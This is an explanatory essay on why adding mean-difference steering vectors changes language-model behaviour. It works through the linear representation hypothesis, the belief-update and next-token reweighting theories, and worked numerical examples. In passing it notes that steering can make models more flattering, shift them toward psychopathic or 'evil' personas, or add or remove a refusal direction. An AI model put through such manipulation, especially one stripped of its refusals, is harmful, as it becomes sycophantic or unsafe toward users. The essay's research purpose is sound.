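# Why adding a mean-difference vector steers a language model, and why no theory yet fully explains it

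## What activation steering is and what needs explaining

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves without retraining it or rewording the prompt. While the model computes its next word, an engineer adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the numbers inside the network, called activations. A suitable vector can make the model more cheerful, more flattering, or more likely to refuse a request. The vector is usually the model's average activations over texts that show the behavior minus its average activations over texts that do not.

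The method is popular. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, surveyed more than 130 papers on steering and closely related methods, over 100 of them from a single year. Prompting did worse than these methods in about three quarters of the papers that compared them, though Wehner and colleagues warn that most such comparisons come from people proposing a steering method. Theory has lagged behind, and knowing what happens inside the model helps explain why a theory is hard to develop.

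### How a transformer computes the next token

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The model starts by turning each token into a list of d numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, d is 4,096. This list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that the rest of the network keeps adding to. The network is a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), and each layer has two parts.

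Attention moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The match between one token's query and an earlier token's key sets a weight, which determines how much of the earlier token's value is copied to the later one. These weights make up the attention pattern. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately, using a non-linear function, so doubling the input doesn't simply double the output.

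Write h for the activation, meaning the residual stream of a token at some layer. In the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, slightly simplified, one layer computes

h_mid = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = h_mid + FeedForward(Norm(h_mid))

Norm (normalization) rescales an activation to a standard size before a block uses it. After the last layer, the model multiplies Norm(h) by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score based on how well the activation lines up with its row. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

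Blocks only add to h, so a vector added at layer 12 is still part of the sum at the end. But every later block also computes its output from the altered h using non-linear functions, and the equations don't guarantee that this output will be sensible.

### The mean-difference recipe

The standard way to make and use a steering vector runs as follows.

1. Collect positive texts, which show the behavior, and negative texts, which don't. Often these are contrastive pairs, such as one question with two opposite answers. Taimeskhanov and his co-authors instead told a model to write 500 responses that exhibit a trait such as "evil" or "joy". For the negative side they asked for the opposite trait, or let the model run on from an empty prompt.
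2. Run the model on all the texts and record the activation at one chosen layer. Some researchers take it at a single token, for instance the one that carries the answer. Others average over every token in the text.
3. Average the positive activations to get μ₊ and the negative ones to get μ₋.
4. Subtract: v = μ₊ − μ₋.
5. On a new prompt, when the computation reaches the chosen layer, replace h by h + αv. The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes the other way.

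Some people add the vector at every token position, and others add it only at the last. Contrastive activation addition, the 2024 version of the method that most later work builds on, adds it at all positions after the user's prompt, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and three polite texts give (3, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3) while three rude ones give (0, 3), (2, 1) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so v = (3, 0). The second number varies for reasons unrelated to politeness, and averaging cancels that variation. If we had used only the first text of each kind, v would have been (3, −2), and the −2 would have come from a chance difference between those two texts.

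Suppose a new prompt has activation (1, 2), and the only possible next tokens are "Certainly", with unembedding row (1, 0), and "No", with row (0, 1). The log-odds of "Certainly", log(p/(1 − p)) where p is its probability, equal the activation's first number minus its second.

| α | h + αv | Log-odds of "Certainly" | Probability of "Certainly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | −1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 2) | 0.5 | 62% |
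| 1 | (4, 2) | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | (7, 2) | 5 | 99% |

The log-odds rise by 3 for every unit of α, without limit, but the probability flattens because it can't exceed 100%.

The toy example leaves out normalization and everything between the chosen layer and the output. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) add their vectors to Qwen2.5 7B at layer 14 of 28, so about half the network still has to process the altered activation. They also point out that adding a vector amounts to changing one layer's bias, the constant the layer adds to its output for every input. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, this changes 4,096 numbers out of about eight billion.

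Values of α from different papers aren't comparable, because vectors and residual streams differ in length. One group sweeps from −3 to 3 and another goes up to 200. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore reports the length of the added vector αv divided by the average length of h at that layer.

### What any theory has to account for

The effect grows with α over a range and then levels off. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would make statements typical of a persona, such as a psychopathic one, and measured the probability of the answer that fits the persona. The probability changed roughly linearly between strengths of −1 and 1 and tapered beyond that. The toy example does the same, so this tapering alone might only reflect that probabilities are bounded.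 But Xu and colleagues measured log-odds, which are unbounded, and still saw a linear stretch, then a bend, then a plateau, so something in the model must also limit the effect. A theory that predicts log-odds will rise forever with α can therefore be right only at moderate strengths, and Bigelow and colleagues limit their claim to that range.

Steering too strongly makes the text incoherent. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a failed restaurant review: "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##". In their measurements, the model's ability to give a coherent, on-topic answer peaks near α = 0 and declines in both directions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same pattern using cross-entropy, which measures how poorly the model predicts real text on average. Over a million tokens of web pages, it was lowest without steering and rose in both directions, so even weak steering does a little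 damage.

The usable range of steering strengths depends on how much accuracy loss one tolerates. For each combination of four models and seven behaviors, Raj looked for the strength with the largest effect that kept accuracy losses on three standard benchmarks within a set limit. He then tested the chosen strengths on fresh questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the nonzero settings still showed their effect and stayed within the limit. With three points, 72.7% did, and raising the limit to five points barely increased that share. The behavioral effects carried over well to the fresh questions, so the main problem was the side effects. One could also ask why moderate steering does so little harm, given that nobody trained the network to cope with it.

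Bigelow and colleagues found that steering typically works in one layer or a few, and that in some models, such as Microsoft's phi-4-mini-instruct, it had no clear effect. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha found that the best layer for extracting a vector that controls refusal was 15 in Gemma 2 2B, 12 in Llama 3.2 3B and 20 in Qwen 3 8B. The best token position also differed. Researchers find these settings by search rather than deriving them from a theory. For each behavior in each model, Raj scans every layer and then tries nine strengths at each of nine neighboring layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) and *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describe attempts to shorten this kind of search, and the first describes current practice as "trial and error".

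The choice of activations to average also matters. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that changing only the texts and token positions used for recording substantially changed how well steering worked. The strongest vectors came from the point where the model was about to produce the behavior. Text that merely contained the behavior did not always yield a good vector.

Even when a vector shifts average behavior the right way, it shifts behavior the wrong way on some prompts. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) puts the share of such prompts at 30 to 50%, but this figure is second-hand and probably doesn't hold for every behavior.

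Finally, a few dozen or a few hundred examples can be enough. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes vectors built from 50 positive and 50 negative samples. Cheng and colleagues use 128 of each and call that standard, and Raj's smallest set has 204 pairs. These sets have far fewer examples than the vector has entries, which number 3,584 or 4,096 in Raj's models. Raj's vectors still clearly beat random vectors of the same length and vectors computed after shuffling the labels, so the small samples do capture something specific to the behavior. This needs explaining because a statistician would normally expect an estimate from so few examples to be mostly noise.

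### What would count as an explanation

A theory of steering should start from assumptions we can check in a real model and derive the effect from them. Saying that the vector "captures honesty" only restates that the vector works.

The theory should also make quantitative predictions. Bigelow and colleagues come closest, with a formula that predicts the model's answer probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. But they first fit the formula's four constants to the steered model's behavior at other strengths. The formula therefore interpolates well, but it can't predict the effect of a new vector until someone has steered the model with that vector and measured the results.

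Practitioners probably most want to know in advance when steering will fail. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) examines whether the activations used to build a vector can predict how well it will work. Its hypothesis is that success depends on how cleanly the positive and negative activations separate. Such a predictor would be useful if the hypothesis holds up, but it could be accurate without anyone knowing why.

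A theory should also let a designer work out what to change. Cheng and colleagues hope that knowing the mechanism would let people judge how robust a vector is, diagnose its failures, and build interventions that do less damage. Based on their analysis, Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the strength at which the output visibly degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect that stays within a quality limit. They acknowledge that this narrows the search but doesn't replace it.

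Researchers who study activation steering don't yet claim to have a full theory of why it works. In their survey, Wehner and colleagues call its success "somewhat surprising" and offer the general reasons that models already represent concepts in a structured way and that networks tolerate some changes to their activations. A slide from Garreau's talk *Towards understanding steering strength* (2026) reads "why should this work? everything is highly non-linear!" and calls the matter "still an open problem". The paper of the same title, which he co-wrote, finds "little theoretical understanding of activation steering as a whole". Bigelow and colleagues write that it is "unclear precisely why activation steering methods work", and Cheng and colleagues that "we lack an interpretable explanation".

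These statements may slightly exaggerate the lack of theory, because researchers presenting a theory have a reason to describe the field as lacking one. Two of the quotations also come from Garreau's work. But the survey proposes no theory of its own, and none of the other papers presents its account as complete. The existing theory seems partial rather than missing, since there are at least four serious explanations.

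One explanation is that models store concepts as directions in activation space, so adding v strengthens one concept and leaves most others alone. Another is that a model's activations encode the next-token probabilities it learned in training, so adding a mean difference raises or lowers each token's odds by an amount those probabilities determine. A third, from statistics, is that the mean difference is the best vector to add if you can only add the same vector to every activation. The last is that the transformer's architecture carries the added vector forward in the residual stream, and that later blocks convert it into a change in the output, mainly through the value side of attention and the feed-forward layers.

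## The view that concepts are directions

People who steer language models usually justify the practice with the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Wehner and colleagues write that early work on activation steering started from this assumption. Another survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), presents the hypothesis as the theory of why such methods work. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found that researchers mean different things by it.

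### Three claims under one name

One claim is that a linear probe, a simple classifier, can estimate well from an activation h whether a concept is present. The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the products (written w·h), and adds a constant b. It then converts the result to a probability with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so p(concept) = σ(w·h + b).

Another claim is that steering, which means moving an activation along a fixed direction d, makes the model's output show more of the concept. The remaining claim is that an activation is a sum of concept directions, h = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …, where each β is the amount of that concept present. On this view the directions are nearly perpendicular, so changing one amount leaves the others roughly unchanged.

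A probe may pick up information that the later layers don't use, in which case the concept is readable but moving along its direction does nothing. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish the formation of a representation, which probes can test, from its use, which only an intervention can test.

A probe's success also depends on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes that sorted the stones into black and white were right only 62 to 75% of the time, but probes that sorted them into "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, reached 99%.

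One worry about the adding claim is that an activation with 4,096 numbers has at most 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, while a language model presumably handles far more concepts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) reports that the number of concepts a model can store can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear probe has to recover each of them. With that many concepts, the directions can't all be exactly perpendicular, so pushing an activation along one will also move it slightly along others.

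A probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of object, although both are lists of numbers of the same length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes this point by changing the coordinates. Suppose the probe's weights and the steering vector are both (1, 1) in one model, and a second model stores the first number of every activation ten times larger, then divides it by ten in the next layer. Leaving normalization aside, the two models compute the same function. But in the second model, the steering vector has to be (10, 1) to have the same effect, and the probe's weights have to be (0.1, 1) to give the same reading. The dot product of the two lists is still 2, but their cosine has fallen from 1 (the same direction) to about 0.2, where 0 would be perpendicular. Steering along a probe's weights therefore assumes that the model's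 own coordinates happen to be the right ones.

Yao and colleagues find a similar conflation in the steering claim. In a well-known study of refusal, Arditi and colleagues added a mean-difference vector to activations, an operation that depends on the vector's length. They also removed each activation's component along that vector, which depends only on the vector's direction. Both operations worked, and Arditi and colleagues took both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept the results but object that the operations test different hypotheses.

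### From word pairs to a theorem

The idea is older than large language models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the word vectors a neural network had learned followed a kind of arithmetic, with "king" minus "queen" close to "man" minus "woman". Adding "woman" minus "man" to "king" should therefore give a vector near "queen", which is steering applied to a single word. Even then, the pattern was inconsistent. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

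Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) define the idea formally and prove results about it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They work at the end of the model, where the score of a token y is λ·γ(y), the dot product of the final activation λ and the token's unembedding row γ(y). The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are the difference between their scores, λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

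Park and colleagues say that a concept such as male→female has a direction in the unembedding if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all similar differences are positive multiples of one vector, γ̄. The reading claim follows because, if the output is one of a pair of such words, the log-odds of the female word are λ·γ̄ times a positive number. That number can differ from pair to pair, but γ̄ stays the same, so it works as a linear probe.

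Steering needs a different vector, λ̄, in the space of activations. Park and colleagues define it through pairs of contexts that differ only in the concept, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". They prove that the product of λ̄ with γ̄ for the target concept must be positive, and that its product with the corresponding vector for every concept that can vary independently of the target, such as language or capitalization, must be zero. Adding c·λ̄ to the activation therefore changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by c times a positive number and leaves the log-odds of "King" against "king" unchanged.

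A good reading direction lines up with its own concept's word differences, while a good steering direction must be perpendicular to the word differences of independent concepts. The two coincide only if the reading directions of independent concepts are perpendicular. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the loss depends only on the products λ·γ(y), and you can stretch λ along one direction and shrink γ to match without changing them. Park and colleagues therefore choose a geometry in which independent concepts are perpendicular. They assume, for example, that knowing whether a randomly drawn vocabulary word is French tells you nothing about whether it is feminine. This gives the formula λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ for the steering direction, where the covariance matrix Cov(γ) records how the entries of the unembedding rows vary together across the vocabulary. Their argument also allows other formulas,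 and they say they have no principle for choosing this one.

They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, using 27 concepts defined by word pairs. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much more closely than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The French→Spanish direction, computed from single words, also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the male→female direction did not. For steering, they used prompts such as "Long live the". Adding the male→female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and left those of "King" against "king" about the same. At a strength of 0.4, the model's top choice was "queen", and "king" had dropped out of the top five. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in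 Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) later extended the definitions to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal.

These results are less surprising than they look. At the last layer, ignoring normalization, adding any fixed vector, even a random one, shifts the log-odds between two given tokens by the same amount on every input. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a single vector can also raise the odds of both "queen" over "king" and "woman" over "man", while leaving other concepts unchanged.

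The larger problem is that hardly anyone steers at the last layer. Park and colleagues state that they don't address the activations of intermediate layers, which are the ones practitioners alter. Theory supports linear structure at the final layer, but experiments tend to find the best probes and the strongest steering in the middle of the network. The studies that found clearly non-linear representations mostly found them at the last layer. Lee and colleagues make this mismatch one of their main criticisms of the literature and list the reason for it as an open problem.

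### Why training might produce directions

Even at the last layer, we still need to explain why word differences line up. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons, both derived in a highly simplified model that contains no transformer. In this model, a list of yes/no concepts, such as royal or female, fully determines the next word. The context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royal but leaves female open. Each context has a vector f and each word a vector g, and training adjusts them until f·g, passed through softmax, gives the right probabilities.

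First, suppose that in any given context that leaves gender open, the odds of the female version of a word against the male version are the same for every such pair of words. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are f·(g(queen) − g(king)), and those of "woman" against "man" are f·(g(woman) − g(man)). If these are equal for every such context vector f, the two differences between word vectors must be the same, except for any part that is perpendicular to all of those context vectors. The condition holds when concepts are statistically independent. Jiang and colleagues admit that it is too strict for real language, where the odds that a ruler is female differ from the odds that a nurse is.

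Their second reason relies on gradient descent, the procedure that trains the model by many small corrections, and doesn't need matching odds. When a context does settle gender, the word of the wrong gender should have a probability near zero. Softmax reaches that only if f·(g(queen) − g(king)) has a very large absolute value, so training keeps increasing it. Earlier results on classifiers show that gradient descent then converges on the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. The two classes of context are the same for every male/female word pair, so every pair ends up with the same direction. If the context vectors are also trained, and start out perpendicular and equally long, the differences between contexts align with the differences between words, which would make the reading direction and the steering direction the same.

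In simulations with three to seven concepts that had random dependencies among them, the differences for a given concept had an average cosine of at least 0.97, as did context differences compared with word differences. In a real model, LLaMA-2 7B, Jiang and colleagues averaged the difference between the final activations for French and Spanish passages and compared it with the directions for the 27 word-pair concepts. It aligned more closely with related concepts than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. This partial alignment seems to be a sign that the mechanism operates in real models alongside many other factors, rather than the strong support Jiang and colleagues consider it, since their proofs cover only a simplified piece of the training problem and only the last layer.

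*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes an "all-or-none" theorem that, under certain conditions, a linear property of this kind holds either in every model that produces the same output probabilities or in none of them. Under those conditions, the details of gradient descent would affect whether a model has the property only by affecting its final output probabilities.

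The training data seems to matter too. Lee and colleagues cite work by Merullo and colleagues (2025), who studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. A linear map from one to the other tended to exist when the two had often appeared together in the training data, and tended not to exist for rarer combinations, such as a company and its chief executive. This result is more relevant to steering than the theorems are, because it comes from intermediate layers. But it is a correlation, and it concerns facts about named things rather than traits like flattery or cheerfulness.

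### The predicted effect of steering

Suppose that a linear probe reads a concept correctly at some layer, and that the model's behavior follows the probability the probe gives. The log-odds of the concept are then w·h + b. Adding m·d to h, where d is the steering vector and m its strength, changes the log-odds to w·h + b + m(w·d). The added term m(w·d) doesn't depend on h, so the hypothesis predicts the same shift in log-odds on every input, proportional to the strength.

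If w·d = 2, each unit of strength adds 2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The table shows this for two prompts, with starting log-odds of −3 and −6.

| Strength m | Log-odds, first prompt | Probability | Log-odds, second prompt | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 4.7% | −6 | 0.2% |
| 1 | −1 | 26.9% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 50% | −3 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 95.3% | 0 | 50% |

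A strength of 1 lifts the first prompt by 22 percentage points and the second by less than 2, though the shift in log-odds is identical. Anyone who measures steering in probabilities will therefore see a vector that works on some prompts and barely touches others, even if the hypothesis is exactly right. (Real vectors vary between inputs by more than this, and some inputs move the wrong way, which a constant shift rules out.)

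The hypothesis also predicts that steering has small side effects, which follows from the adding claim. If another concept has a probe with weights w′, steering changes that concept's log-odds by m(w′·d). This change is near zero if the concepts' directions are nearly perpendicular and each probe's weights point along its own concept's direction.

The weakest premise is that a model's behavior changes as the probe's output does. Nothing in the algebra supports this, and a model could form a direction without using it. Testing whether the formula holds for a real model requires steering the model and observing its behavior.

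### Steering as a change in belief

The most precise test so far comes from Bigelow and colleagues, who first released their preprint in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They treat a model's probability of acting on a concept as a belief, in the statistical sense of a probability that evidence can update. Bayes' rule says that the log-odds after seeing evidence equal the log-odds beforehand, called the prior, plus a term for the strength of the evidence. Examples in the prompt supply evidence. Steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so Bigelow and colleagues assign it to the prior. Their formula for the log-odds of the target concept is

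log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. The slope a corresponds to w·d in the derivation above. The exponent α, which Bigelow and colleagues fit to the data, is unrelated to steering strength. It allows for the finding in earlier studies that each additional example counts for less. If every example carried the same weight, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Some equations in the paper flip the sign of the log-odds, but in this final formula a higher value always means more of the target behavior.

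The formula also predicts when the model will switch over. The target behavior becomes more likely than not once the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With made-up values of a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, an unsteered model needs 36 examples in its prompt to have even odds of producing the behavior. It needs 16 at a steering strength of 1 and 4 at a strength of 2. With 16 examples, the model produces the behavior 12% of the time without steering, 50% at strength 1 and 88% at strength 2, so a small change in strength can look like a sudden change in the model's behavior.

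Bigelow and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five sets of 1,000 questions, one for each of five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist, and someone who believes that life has no meaning. In each set, the in-character answer was "Yes" to half the questions and "No" to the other half, so a model couldn't score well by always answering "Yes". They put up to 128 questions, answered in character, into the prompt. They steered at layer 12 with a mean-difference vector and recorded the probability of the in-character answer to a new question.

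The formula's correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior at strengths left out of the fitting is an average over these five personas. The predicted crossover points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones. The correlation for behavior was 0.98 in Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. It was 0.96 in a task without personas, where the model had to learn scrambled labels for the sentiment of financial news. For traits that the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science, it fell to 0.87.

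These numbers are less impressive than they look. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula's four constants separately for each combination of model and dataset. Of the 33 strengths they tried, 21 lay between −1 and 1 at intervals of 0.1, and they left out about three neighboring strengths at a time. Most of the left-out strengths were therefore within a few tenths of strengths used to fit the formula. Correlation is also a weak test when probabilities climb from near 0 to near 1, since almost any S-shaped curve in roughly the right place will correlate highly with them.

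The more convincing evidence is that the formula fits well without a term for the interaction between steering strength and the number of examples. It can do so only if a unit of steering adds about the same log-odds after 2 examples as after 20, which might not have been true. This evidence is weaker for long prompts, where the in-character answer is already close to certain at every strength, leaving little difference to measure.

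The fit is weaker evidence that steering changes a prior belief, because any influence that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds would match the data equally well. An S-shaped response to steering also doesn't depend on the linear representation hypothesis, since one can derive such curves from next-token probabilities alone.

Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The linear effect holds only over a bounded range of strengths, from −3 to 3 for the psychopath, Machiavellian and narcissist personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Outside that range, the model's answers move toward chance, even after many examples. The formula doesn't explain why steering works in only one layer or a few. They also fit the formula to averages over 100 random sets of examples, and an average can rise smoothly even when the results for individual prompts don't.

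A side experiment by Bigelow and colleagues challenges the hypothesis. They computed the vector for the psychopath persona from questions that came after one or more in-character examples, instead of from single questions. The direction changed abruptly with the first added example, and the new vectors steered more weakly than the original, even after rescaling to the same length. If psychopathy had one direction at that layer, all these vectors should have pointed roughly the same way, and the extra examples should if anything have given a cleaner estimate. The paper does not explain the result.

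*Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, complicates the adding claim. The researchers gave a model stories one sentence at a time and asked after each sentence how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was, from 0 to 10. Linear probes predicted the ratings well from activations recorded before the model saw any question about emotions, and adding a vector for an emotion moved the ratings toward it. But the emotions did not behave like independent directions. The ratings lay on a low-dimensional surface with positive emotions at one end and negative ones at the other, and the distances between emotions in the ratings correlated at 0.92 with those in the activations. The derivation behind the belief formula assumes that concepts are nearly perpendicular, which may be reasonable for a persona against its absence but describes happiness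 and sadness poorly.

### Whether the explanation is circular

Steerability, the claim that adding a vector changes a model's behavior, is one of the three claims that make up the hypothesis. Using the hypothesis to explain why steering works is therefore partly circular.

This circular reasoning appears in the literature. Lee and colleagues cite steering work by Turner and colleagues as empirical evidence for the hypothesis, and Wehner and colleagues cite Turner's work as an example of research that started from the hypothesis. Bigelow and colleagues include the success of steering in their definition of linearity and then assume linearity to derive the effect of steering.

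It is also hard to say what would count against the hypothesis. The strong form, that models represent every concept as a direction, is false. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and, when adding two-digit numbers, arrange the numbers in a spiral. Most papers rely on the weak form, that models represent some concepts as directions. No counterexample can refute it, because the concept in question may not be one of those. Failed steering doesn't refute it either. When their vectors had no clear effect on phi-4-mini-instruct, Bigelow and colleagues suggested that the model may represent beliefs non-linearly, that their method of building vectors may be at fault, or that the model may not represent the concept at all. Any of these could be true, but because the weak form is compatible with both successful and failed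 steering, it doesn't explain either result.

The best reply is to derive steerability from the hypothesis's other claims instead of counting it as evidence. Reading a concept doesn't presuppose steering it, since a researcher can train a probe on unaltered activations. If the probe works, it follows algebraically that steering should raise the log-odds linearly, at a rate of w·d on every input. Each part of this prediction could turn out wrong. To keep such tests rigorous, Lee and colleagues propose that anyone who invokes the hypothesis should name the model, layer, concept and data, and say whether the claim is about how a representation forms or how the model uses it.

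Some of the existing evidence meets this standard. Park and colleagues built their steering vectors from the vocabulary alone, before doing any steering, and then found the predicted effects, although only at the last layer. For the middle layers, Lee and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2025), which found that probing and steering both worked best at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model for behaviors from sycophancy to refusal. This is expected if probes and steering vectors act on the same representation, but a shared best layer could have other causes. The formula that Bigelow and colleagues tested partly meets the standard, because it predicts a constant shift across prompts of different lengths, which doesn't follow from steerability alone.

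In the derivation, the slope is w·d, which anyone with a probe could calculate before steering the model. Bigelow and colleagues instead fitted the slope to the steered model's behavior, because they argued that the vectors people use in practice are not the true concept directions. Their results therefore support the predicted shape of the curve but don't explain its steepness. Testing the predicted slope would require training a probe on the persona questions at layer 12, taking the dot product of its weights and the steering vector, and comparing the result with the fitted slope.

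## The view that steering reweights learned next-token probabilities

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive, from training alone, how adding a mean-difference vector changes a model's next-token probabilities. They don't assume that models store concepts as directions, which wouldn't by itself predict the effect. Training teaches a language model how likely each token is after each context (the text so far), so the activation for a context must encode those probabilities. The difference between the average activations for two kinds of text then encodes how much likelier each token is after one kind than after the other. Adding that difference to an activation multiplies each token's probability by a factor that the training data determine.

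### The simplified model

The proofs use the unconstrained features model, which is much simpler than a transformer and has no layers, attention or normalization. Each context has its own vector h, which training can set to any value. A matrix W with one row per token, like the unembedding in a real model, turns h into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The justification is that large networks are flexible enough to produce almost any activation that training requires, so the activations can be treated as free parameters.

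The training data are just as simple. The vocabulary is split into non-overlapping sets of equal size, each representing a concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues give an example with three lowercase, three uppercase and three Greek letters. Each context contains letters from only one set, but the next letter can come from any set. Each letter has one probability after contexts from its own set and a lower one after all other contexts, much as "e" is likelier after "languag" than after "LANGUAG". Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real texts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words.

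They also assume a perfect fit, meaning that the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the training data. This is realistic for the toy problem, where their trained model reached a loss of 1.3318 and the lowest possible loss was 1.3317.

### From a mean difference to a reweighting

The key result takes a few lines of algebra.

1. The scores for a context are Wh. After steering they are W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv, so steering adds the same list of numbers, αWv, to the scores in every context.
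2. Since v is a difference of two averages, Wv is the average of the scores over the positive contexts minus their average over the negative ones.
3. Because the fit is perfect, the score of token z after context c is log p(z | c), plus a constant that is the same for every token.
4. Apart from such constants, the entry of Wv for token z is therefore M(z), the average of log p(z | c) over the positive contexts minus its average over the negative ones.
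5. Softmax ignores any constant added to all the scores. The steered probabilities are

p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose that in the nine-letter example each letter has probability 0.30 after its own kind of context and 1/60 after the others, and that we steer from uppercase toward lowercase. A lowercase letter is then 18 times more likely after a positive context than after a negative one, so its M is log 18, or about 2.9. Uppercase letters get −2.9 and Greek letters get 0. If we steer an uppercase context at strength 1, the probabilities become exactly those of a lowercase context. If we steer a Greek context with the same vector and strength, the lowercase letters get a combined probability of about one half. If the negative contexts were half uppercase and half Greek, uppercase and Greek letters would both get an M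 of about −1.4, so which concepts steering suppresses depends on the choice of negative texts.

This makes the mean difference a natural choice, because averaging activations amounts to averaging log-probabilities. The model doesn't really explain why a few examples are enough, though. It assumes that all contexts of one kind have the same next-letter probabilities, so one lowercase text and one uppercase text would already give the exact M.

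### Why most tokens rise and then fall

For example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and M values of 2, 1 and 0. Steering at strength 1 multiplies the probabilities by e², e and 1, which gives 1.48, 0.82 and 0.50, and then divides each result by their sum, 2.79. The last column of the table shows the average of M under the steered probabilities.

| α | First token (M = 2) | Second token (M = 1) | Third token (M = 0) | Average M |
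|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 32% | 33% | 1.03 |
| 1 | 53% | 29% | 18% | 1.35 |
| 2 | 80% | 16% | 4% | 1.76 |

The second token gains at first because steering takes probability away from the third. It then loses to the first token, whose factor grows faster. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of any token z changes with α at the rate

p_α(z)·(M(z) − average M)

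A token's probability therefore rises as long as its M is above the current average. The average always increases with α because its rate of change is the variance of M, which can't be negative. In the example, the average passes 1 at α ≈ 0.46, where the second token's probability peaks. The probability of a token with the highest M keeps rising, and that of a token with the lowest M only falls.

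Their first theorem also covers the order of the peaks. In the simplified data, M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token, so off-target tokens peak at a lower steering strength than target tokens. Over some range of strengths, the probabilities of off-target tokens are therefore already falling while those of target tokens are still rising.

In this model, most tokens' probabilities would also rise and then fall if v were a random vector, because adding it would still multiply each token's probability by the exponential of α times some score. When v is a mean difference, the tokens with positive scores are those of the target concept.

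### The growth of the target concept

The second theorem is about the total probability of a concept's tokens. The log-odds of this probability change with α at a rate equal to the average M of tokens inside the concept minus the average M of tokens outside it, with both averages taken under the steered probabilities. This difference is always positive for the target concept, so its probability rises from 0 toward 1 along an S-shaped curve.

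If the gap were constant, the curve would be an exact sigmoid, as in the belief model of Bigelow and colleagues, but in general the gap changes with strength. If the first token in the table is the whole target concept, the gap shrinks from 1.63 at strength 0 to 1.38 at strength 1 and 1.18 at strength 2, and approaches 1 as strength increases further. The log-odds rise from −1.39 to 0.12 and then to 1.39, so the second unit of strength raises them a little less than the first.

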